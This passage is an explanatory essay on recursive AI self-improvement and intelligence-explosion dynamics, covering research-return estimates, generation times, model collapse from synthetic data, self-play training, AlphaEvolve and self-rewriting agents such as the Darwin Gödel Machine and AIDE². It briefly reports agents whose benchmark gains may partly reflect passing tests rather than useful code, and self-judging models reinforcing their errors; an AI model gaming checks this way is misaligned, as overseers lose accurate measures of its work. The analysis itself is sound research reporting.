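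Later estimates look more favourable to acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that, if $r$ stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else ran short, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

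In the simple model above, software has to become about 130 times better before the pace rises tenfold if $r$ is 1.9, but a million times better if $r$ is 1.2. But $r$ can't stay constant forever, and Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given stock of hardware allows. They see no reason why that limit should lie only slightly above human ability, but it would have to be far higher to allow a millionfold improvement than a 130-fold one.

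Counting better AI as more researchers has a deeper problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper treats this as implausible and separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. A loop could be strong in one and weak in the other. Historical estimates of $r$ mostly measure efficiency, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

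### Growth spurts and low ceilings

Elasticities can change as software improves, so a loop that accelerates now may stall later. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

Suppose that training a model takes two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Let $A_1$ be the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and $A_2$ the efficiency of the one it can. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency is given by

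$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}$$

As $A_2$ rises, the improvable process makes up less of the total cost, so further gains in it matter less. If it starts at 95% of the cost, making it free still leaves the other 5%, so overall efficiency can rise at most 20-fold.

The acceleration ends long before that limit. With the elasticities that gave a total of 1.2 above, overall progress stops speeding up once the improvable process is about 2.5 times as efficient as at the start. That process still accounts for 88% of the cost at that point, but each gain now adds a little less to overall efficiency, and therefore to the capability that feeds back into research. Someone who measured the loop at the start would have found self-sustaining acceleration and could easily have extrapolated it much too far.

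A low ceiling has a similar effect. A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip. If a kernel already achieves 50% of the chip's theoretical maximum, even a very good AI can at most double its performance. In the accelerating example, one doubling shortens the next by 13%, but a loop that worked only on this kernel would have no second doubling to shorten.

Neither kind of stall has to be permanent. AI may start to improve the process that was limiting progress, and some algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude without reaching a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the largest boosts will come in work whose results take few resources to verify, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller ones in work whose results take many, such as designing new architectures. If so, the early spurts will come from the parts of AI research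 with the best external feedback, and the parts that take more resources to verify will increasingly determine the overall pace.

The acceleration could also be confined to some abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and that AI may not be much better at medicine or management. Shortages of data in those fields could hold back broader ability even while algorithmic efficiency rose rapidly. But a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover, for example, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

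### The time that one round takes

In the accelerating example, the doubling times shrink towards zero. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that real feedback loops can't follow such a curve. The equations treat improvement as continuous, with each bit of progress immediately helping to produce the next. In reality, a better pretraining method can't contribute to research through a new model until someone has trained that model. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the loop once.

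If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. Suppose $A$ starts at 1 and improves at a rate of $A^2$. If it improves continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gains arrive only once per unit of time, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million, but it never becomes infinite.

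The process can reach infinity only if its rounds get shorter so quickly that their total length is finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the chips they were improving. Each doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

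Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If the first round takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each round.

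A falling doubling time is therefore weak evidence about the generation time. A one-year round that makes AI 16 times better has an average doubling time of three months, but nobody can use the improved system until the year ends. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also warns that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next.

It is unclear how short the rounds can get. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains can shorten training as well as make models better. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it larger. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

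Ord accepts that rounds can become much shorter but thinks it very unlikely that their length can approach zero. Some loops are already very short, since an agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

Ord argues convincingly against infinite capability, but he doubts that anyone in the field literally expects it. Forecasts of an explosion require much less. Chan and colleagues use "explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into months or less, which is compatible with a minimum generation time. The loop-strength rule also still works as a test for acceleration. Even if every round takes equally long, growth speeds up as long as each round multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last.

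Ord sketches a likely path in which progress starts at a human-speed exponential rate, accelerates as the rounds get shorter, settles into a much faster exponential once they can't shrink further, and levels off near some upper limit. For instance, if every round makes AI 50% better and rounds shrink from six months to one, yearly growth rises from a factor of 2.25 to a factor of about 130, then holds there while rounds stay at one month.

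In Ord's analysis, an elasticity above one over some measured range is only limited evidence for an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves far outside that range. He suggests that AI companies should report their generation times as well, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

In July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't find this especially reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

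## Training on data that models generate

In the generated-data loop, a model writes problems, answers or reasoning, and a new model trains on whatever passes a filter. If the new model is better, it can write better data for the next round.

AI companies already train on model output at scale. The Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how major developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the output of their largest ones. This practice, called distillation, transfers ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. It can't improve the strongest model, because there is no stronger model to copy. Training a better successor on that model's output requires filtering the output or spending more computation on each example.

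### What happens without a filter

Suppose the "model" is just a bell curve. Someone draws $n$ numbers from a true bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws $n$ numbers from the fitted curve, and fits again. The fit uses the sample's own mean, which always sits a little closer to the sampled points than the true mean does. The measured variance (the average squared distance from the mean) therefore comes out slightly too small. On average, each round multiplies it by

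$$1-\frac{1}{n}$$

With $n=100$, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, since $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. A few runs that keep much more raise the average, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

Statisticians usually correct for this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction, the variance falls to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves only 96% of the original variance.

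"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports the best-known experiment on model collapse. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote its own continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on that dataset, and so on, in five separate runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later generations lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each round, the loss was minor. Asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on generated text mentioned a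 St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the results worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so each dataset was less varied than random samples from the same model would have been.

### Keeping the original data

In the harsher version of that experiment, each model's output replaced all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested adding the output to the earlier data instead. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. In every round, the latest model wrote a new collection of stories as large as the original, and a fresh model trained either on that collection alone or on all the data so far. Replacing the data raised the error at every model size, while accumulating it kept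 the error level or lowered it. The larger quantity of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on a fully synthetic dataset that grew just as fast still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple statistical model shows why. For a straight-line fit with random noise, let $c$ be the error of the first model, which trains on real data. After $n$ rounds the error is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=c\,n \qquad\text{or}\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

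If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds its full noise, and after 100 rounds the squared error is 100 times the original. If the data accumulate instead, the data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total. Their noise shifts the fit by $1/i$ as much, which adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. After 100 rounds the error is only about 1.63 times the original, and it never exceeds 1.65 times.

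Accumulation limits the damage, but the result is still worse than at the start, and in this model the generated data never help. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

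Adding new data to old is much closer to practice than replacing the old data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that developers don't discard existing internet data after training a model. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. The paper also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one team called that collapse, while another took the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids it. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare material but not to decline catastrophically.

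On the open web, however, nobody labels which text came from a model. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case for a bell curve fitted repeatedly to data. Each round adds a batch that mixes real and generated samples, and the next fit treats them all alike. The fit approaches the true curve as long as real data keep arriving fast enough. Any constant share of real data above zero is enough, as in Zenil's simpler model, and so is a share that shrinks slowly enough. If all batches are the same size, a real share of $1/\ln t$ in round $t$ is enough (14% in round 1,000), but a share of $1/\sqrt{t}$ isn't (3% in round 1,000).

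The result describes the very long run, and progress towards it can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error falls about as fast as with real data alone. If 95% is generated, halving the squared error eventually takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of twice as much.

Evidence from real language models is mixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from further data. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on different mixtures and found that those with larger synthetic shares performed worse. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that a single round of large-scale training on the right kind and proportion of synthetic text can help substantially, although models trained on textbook-style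 text showed signs of collapse. The type of synthetic text therefore matters as well as its share, and a company can avoid harmful mixtures by testing them on small models first.

Preventing degeneration does not make an unfiltered loop a source of progress. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) now accept that a vanishing share of outside data can prevent degeneration, but add that if training works perfectly, a model trained to reproduce its predecessor's output will only reproduce it.

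### Keeping only correct answers

The most successful filter compares answers with a known solution. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, people supply questions and their answers. The model writes several attempts at each question, including all the reasoning, and gets a reward for each attempt whose final answer is right. A simpler variant, which Chen and colleagues trace to a method called STaR, keeps the successful attempts and trains the model on them like ordinary text.

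This filter checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses get through. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 55% right, and 27% of the solutions that pass the filter contain reasoning that didn't lead to the answer. Checking each step would catch these guesses, but step-by-step labels cost much more.

A correct reward signal doesn't guarantee stable training either. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which coding models trained on a genuine pass-or-fail reward. The share of problems they solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Since the reward was correct, the collapse came from how training updated the model.

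A more basic limit is that a model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts succeed or all fail. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 16 attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success, and if it solves the question 99% of the time, they have the same chance of including a failure. As the model improves, more of a fixed question set becomes too easy, and someone has to write harder questions.

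### Models that set their own tasks

In self-play, the model does that job. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, mentioned earlier, in which a model sets and solves its own coding tasks. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the true output. The same model then has to work out the output from the program and input, a possible input from the program and output, or the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python also checks the solution.

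To keep the tasks useful, the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $s$ is the success rate over several attempts, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\end{cases}$$

The proposer earns a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it completes seven times. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that are barely solvable, and it has to find harder ones as the solver improves.

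The gains were large for models of that size. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics despite training only on code. The best results beat those of models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples.

"Zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the starting models had already been trained on huge amounts of human text. The version with more prior training on code gained more, so part of the improvement may come from making better use of what the model had already learned. Larger models gained more from the same procedure, as a self-reinforcing loop would require, but a comparison across model sizes doesn't show that the gains continue over many rounds.

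*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar division of labour without the external check. A Challenger model writes problems, and a majority vote among a Solver model's answers supplies the labels. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter version gained 3.81 points on general reasoning.

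But the quality of the labels fell with each round. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that 79% of the majority answers were right in the first round and 63% by the third, as judged against a stronger model. The labels got worse because the Challenger is rewarded most for problems on which the Solver's answers split, and a majority vote is least reliable on those problems. According to *Literature Review*, a blog summary of the paper, this is why the gains tend to collapse after several rounds.

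In Absolute Zero, Python runs hard programs as reliably as easy ones, so the labels stay accurate as the tasks get harder. In R-Zero, the model's scores rise at first, but each improvement makes the next round's data worse, which is the opposite of recursive self-improvement.

### Slowing the decline

Training on majority-vote answers can keep improving a model for longer if its answers stay varied. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compares a method that rewards only agreement with one that also rewards novel reasoning. The researchers tracked how often the majority of 16 answers was right on a mathematics competition. This share rose early and then levelled off when only agreement was rewarded, but with the novelty reward it rose for longer and levelled off at a higher level, so the model was generating better labels for its own later training.

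A model can also judge open-ended answers. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and grades responses, and both skills can improve together at first. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that such rewards favour mistakes the model is confident about, so training strengthens the errors it is least likely to notice. A separate judge helps only up to a point. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) reports gains on conversation using only training data the model generated, and acknowledges that the judge's quality limits how good the model can become.

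Screening tasks before training may matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested the two separately on models that predict the output of programs. With a strict gate on which self-written tasks could enter the training set, training stayed stable under every reward, even one for self-agreement alone. Without the gate, no reward kept it stable. Surprisingly, when the solver was rewarded for self-agreement, training collapsed faster if the task writer had access to the true answers, because the clean tasks let the solver settle more quickly on consistent but false answers. These results suggest that R-Zero's tasks might be as much of a problem as its voting. But strict gates are easiest to build for tasks that a computer can run, and for those tasks the computer can usually supply the answer too.

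### The strongest results of 2026

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses no human text. A generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and a learner model that starts from random parameters learns to predict the bytes they output. The generator earns reward for programs that push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. The learner never saw natural data, but it predicted such data better as the researchers used more computation. It also learned new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

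This answers part of the objection to Absolute Zero, since nothing in the model came from people's writing. Apparently programs and natural data share enough structure for training on one to help with the other. But computation alone can't supply facts about the outside world, so the method could reduce how much human data a model needs but not replace it.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (November 2026) reports in unusual detail what happens over several rounds of such training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own tasks, and an interpreter supplied the answers. The researchers ran the loop three separate times, for three generations each, and tested the resulting models on 889 items that the original model had not solved. The models solved an average of 34 items after one generation, 57 after two and 70 after three, so each generation added less than the one before.

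Progress slowed because later generations missed more of the items that their predecessors had solved. Across the three copies, these losses rose from 0 to 26 to 66, while the number of newly solved items stayed near 100 (103, 95 and 103). Some of the losses may be chance, as a model can solve an item on one attempt and miss it on the next. If most are real forgetting, better ways of preserving old skills could keep the loop going longer.

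In the same project, a version of the loop without the interpreter appeared to work, but most of the measured gain came from the model adapting to the test's format. That gain didn't carry over when the researchers asked the questions in neutral wording. The learning method also mattered. Three variants that used the model's verified reasoning or reinforcement learning with penalties solved only 21, 4 and 12 of the 889 items after three rounds.

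The table applies the earlier four questions to each kind of filter.

| Filter | Independent of the model? | Open to tampering? | Close to the goal? | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No check to tamper with | Rewards imitation | Nothing | No source of progress; harmful if output replaces human data |
| Known answers to human questions | Yes | Through lucky guesses and leaked answers | Close in mathematics and well-tested code | Cheap to check, expensive to write | Works well until the questions get too easy |
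| Running code on self-set tasks | Yes | Little, if the model can't reach the checker | Exact for the task, which may not be worth learning | Usually seconds | Best prospect for a lasting loop, though gains have shrunk by the third round |
| Majority vote | No | By agreeing on a wrong answer | Only where the model is usually right | Several extra answers | Good for a few rounds |
| Model as judge | Partly | Through style and confident errors | As close as the judge is competent | One or more model calls | Useful up to the judge's own level |
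| Human experts | Yes | Through persuasive errors | Closest, where experts agree | Minutes to hours of paid time | Reliable, but limited by the supply of experts |

### Whether data will run short

If running code is the best filter, the loop will be strongest in programming and mathematics. That may be enough to speed up AI research, much of which is programming. Whether it's enough to sustain the acceleration depends partly on how much past progress came from better data.

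The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. If a cleaner dataset lets a company match last year's model with less computation, that counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, even if the training algorithm hasn't changed. If Millidge is right, estimates of the return to research effort partly reflect the work of people who collected, cleaned and wrote data. An automated laboratory would have to continue that work too, and better ideas about network design wouldn't replace it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge among those who think a lack of high-quality data could hold back AI capabilities.

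AI developers could run short of raw text. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quadrillion tokens are available for pretraining. Llama 3 used 1.5% of that, which leaves room for fewer than two further tenfold increases in training data.

The main counter-evidence is a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues, which suggests that algorithmic progress could itself relieve the data shortage. They found that most of this progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as having more data. If data efficiency doubled every year, a fixed dataset would be as useful after ten years as one about 1,000 times larger is today.

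The two findings contradict each other less than they seem to. A model also learns more per token from cleaner text, so cleaner text would look like data-augmenting progress in a statistical comparison of models over time. If most of that progress came from learning methods, AI could continue it with a fixed stock of text, but if most of it came from better text, people or AI would have to keep improving the text. Learning more from each token doesn't help in a field that has no data.

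### The supply of training environments

Agents are more likely to run short of training environments, the simulated workplaces in which they practise, than of text. Transformer reports that over about two years, AI companies' spending on external data rose to billions of dollars a year. That is small compared with the tens of billions they spend on computing power, but it excludes the data they generate themselves. By some guesses, generating data takes around 20% of a company's compute, which would add billions more.

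Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint. An environment that trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input needs tasks written by people skilled at such attacks, and few people have that skill. Recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre warned that companies that scale up too quickly will "just produce slop".

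Models can already build some environments themselves. In Absolute Zero, a simple example, Python provides both the environment and the score. Chen and colleagues list similar successes with geographic analysis programs, formal theorem proving and difficult mathematics problems, all of which rely on a program or proof checker. Another system turns a computer-use agent's failures into new practice tasks with checkable results.

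Writing a good scoring rule is harder. According to Chen and colleagues, models that design rewards make characteristic mistakes, such as rewarding too freely or misunderstanding the environment, and they do better when they can test and revise a reward over many rounds. A mistake in the scoring rule does more damage than a mistake in one task, because it trains the wrong behaviour on every example. The problems in self-play also tend to become less varied over time, because the model writing them settles on the kinds that earn it the most reward.

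Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, so the supply of environments could become part of the feedback loop. That's most plausible for software, where AI companies' own engineers can spot a bad environment. It's less plausible for a hospital or a chip factory, where neither the model nor the people training it can recognize good work. Critics see a catch-22 here, because a model needs real data to simulate such a workplace accurately, but the simulation was meant to make up for the lack of that data.

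### How much real experience AI needs

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought and co-author of the estimates of $r$ above, expects AI to get past this problem quickly. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. So learning methods far more efficient than today's must be possible, and automated researchers might find them. A system that could learn law, medicine and video games from little data in each would probably need only a small sample of real-world tasks to confirm that its learning method worked elsewhere. Davidson also expects money to help fill any remaining gaps, and told Transformer that the market economy would find a way to do so.

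Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, doubts that AI could even automate its own research without large amounts of new data. Running a computing cluster or coordinating dozens of research projects takes skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects that gathering enough recordings for a first attempt would take months, and that the attempt would fail. He thinks such delays would add several years to a takeoff. He also suspects that automated researchers will be worst at finding new learning methods.

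Davidson's comparison shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone can find the method soon. The teenager also starts with years of experience moving around in the world, so 20 hours understates the data a person needs. Reed's example assumes that AI must imitate experts. In Absolute Zero, models improved without expert demonstrations because they could try things and see the result. If companies can give AI that kind of practice in more fields, they will need far fewer recordings.

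Models learn more slowly from practice when each result takes longer to arrive. Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because companies can't let a learning car crash millions of times. If each result takes two years, a decade allows only five rounds of learning, however many trials run in parallel.

In other areas, such as judging research proposals, experts disagree about the right answer. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a test in which models judge 1,099 proposals that human reviewers had already scored. All twelve frontier models tested tended to be too optimistic. A loop that used these models to filter proposals would keep too many weak ones. Human reviewers' scores are also a noisy standard to train against.

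Better learning methods would reduce the number of observations AI needs in such fields, but not the time each one takes. As Transformer notes, AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

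## Searching for better code, agents and architectures

When AI software can be scored automatically, a model can repeatedly edit and test it without human help, and the model needs no further training. The software might be a routine for training models, an agent's scaffold or a neural network's architecture.

### The search algorithm

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a working program, however crude, and a function that scores it. The system then repeats four steps:

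1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes an edit to the parent.
3. A computer runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score.

The database keeps varied programs as well as the top scorers. A search that always edited the current best program could get stuck on a design that no small edit improves. In tests on two mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve did worse with the same amount of compute when the model had to start from the initial program every time.

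Evolutionary search is decades old, but earlier versions used hand-written rules to change programs. A language model proposes better-informed changes, so the search needs fewer attempts. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of model samples to evolve a single function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can evolve hundreds of lines. The method isn't hard to copy. An open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

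### What AlphaEvolve saved

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Its work on Google's own computing matters more for AI progress.

One task was to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take new jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve developed a short scoring rule for choosing machines, using a simulator built from past workloads. The rule beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, so Google deployed it in all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

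Another task was to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel splits each large multiplication into tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size. The search used half of the real input shapes, and the other half were kept for testing the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Those two figures imply that the kernel takes up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could save.

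AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a model helped make its successors more efficient to train, but this feedback loop was weak. If pretraining efficiency triples every year, as one estimate above suggests, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. They didn't test whether the savings led to a model that was better at this kind of search. They did find that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models than with a small one alone, so better models do help with at least part of the research.

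A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported wider use. In two days the system found better rules for managing cached data, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain was probably larger than Gemini's 1% because its engineers had left more improvements to find.

### Agents that rewrite agents

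The same search can work on an agent's code. A theoretical "Gödel machine" rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The search began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent from the archive studied the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The underlying language model never changed.

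After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run scored on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

Much of this improvement carried over to benchmarks and models that the search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of tasks compared with the original's 20%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used during the search, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of that benchmark's tasks, and the original solved 19%.

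According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. Some of the measured gain may therefore be in passing tests rather than in writing code that people would use.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that codes better will also be better at rewriting itself, since rewriting is a coding task. They tested this by running the search with the original agent making all the changes. That version improved at first but soon levelled off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, but it doesn't establish that the improvement accelerated.

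An agent's score also doesn't reliably predict how well its descendants will do. Twice in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version did worse than its parent, and a search without an archive might have abandoned that line. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants. This is closer to measuring the agent's ability to produce improvements than using its own score.

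People still designed the procedure that chose which agents to modify. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MetaSkill-Evolve* that self-improvement isn't recursive if an agent gets better at its tasks but the improvement procedure stays fixed.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

The company Weco AI tested this distinction most directly. It first reported its results in July 2026, according to *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) in the newsletter The Innermost Loop, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. In Weco's system, AIDE², a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle (the inner loop), while another agent rewrites the research agent (the outer loop). The research agent sees a public score for each task, but the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it does better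 on hidden data. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so a rewrite can't do better just by spending more.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which became the new best version. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version, AIDE₈₅, also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks. One of these involved the core of a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem that was not among the tasks used for selection.

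The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its entire history at each step. AIDE₈₅ instead divides its effort among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a new strategy on its best solution. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for further attempts. Another added rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, never changed which solution the agent chose.

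The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that improvements build on each other. Suppose the 99 rewrites had been independent attempts, all drawn from the same range of quality as the original. The second agent graded would then have a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of new records is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{100}\approx 4.2$$

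Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, for an average of 4.3 across all three. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because lucky grades wouldn't carry over to them.

The eight-day run also wasn't strictly self-improvement, because Weco's production agent drove the outer loop throughout and was improving a related, stripped-down agent. To find out whether an improved agent was better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put AIDE₄₇, the best agent from the first half of the run, in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Both started by rewriting AIDE₄₇, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

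The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level in about 20 steps, against about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied too much to support a conclusion. Srikanth and colleagues say a decisive test would be too expensive. So AIDE² can produce a better research agent, but we don't yet know whether that agent speeds up the next improvement. The production agent was a strong baseline, though, and an automatically discovered agent that only matches it could save years of engineering.

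### Speed tests and the return to spending

Anthropic has repeatedly tested different Claude models on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speedup for real training. The figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and frontier training code is far less inefficient. The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code. The comparison with people is less complete because the human figure covers at most one working day, and a person with a month might speed up the code much more.

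Neither number shows how the result depends on spending. A search finds the easy improvements first, so each further hour yields fewer. A larger budget buys more hours, while a better agent can find harder improvements. If newer models only found the same improvements sooner, all models would reach the same speedup given enough time. The rise from 3 to 52 suggests that newer models also reach speedups that older ones couldn't, unless much of it came from longer or more expensive runs.

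Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the study of loop strength described earlier, surveyed ways to measure how agents' ability changes with spending in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. One natural measure is the budget at which people overtake the agent. Suppose an agent can make a program four times as fast for \$50 and six times as fast for \$5,000, while a skilled person charges \$800 for a fourfold speedup and \$8,000 for an eightfold one. If each one's speedup grows by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in spending, the two curves cross at about \$2,500. That crossing point is an expenditure horizon, by analogy with the time horizon, and the agent is the better buy only below it.

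This budget is more useful than the best speedup alone for judging a feedback loop, because an agent that beats people only on small budgets will take over many minor optimisations but leave the expensive breakthroughs to them. Public contests make it possible to compare agents with people. METR has separated the human and agent contributions to one such contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model as fast as possible.

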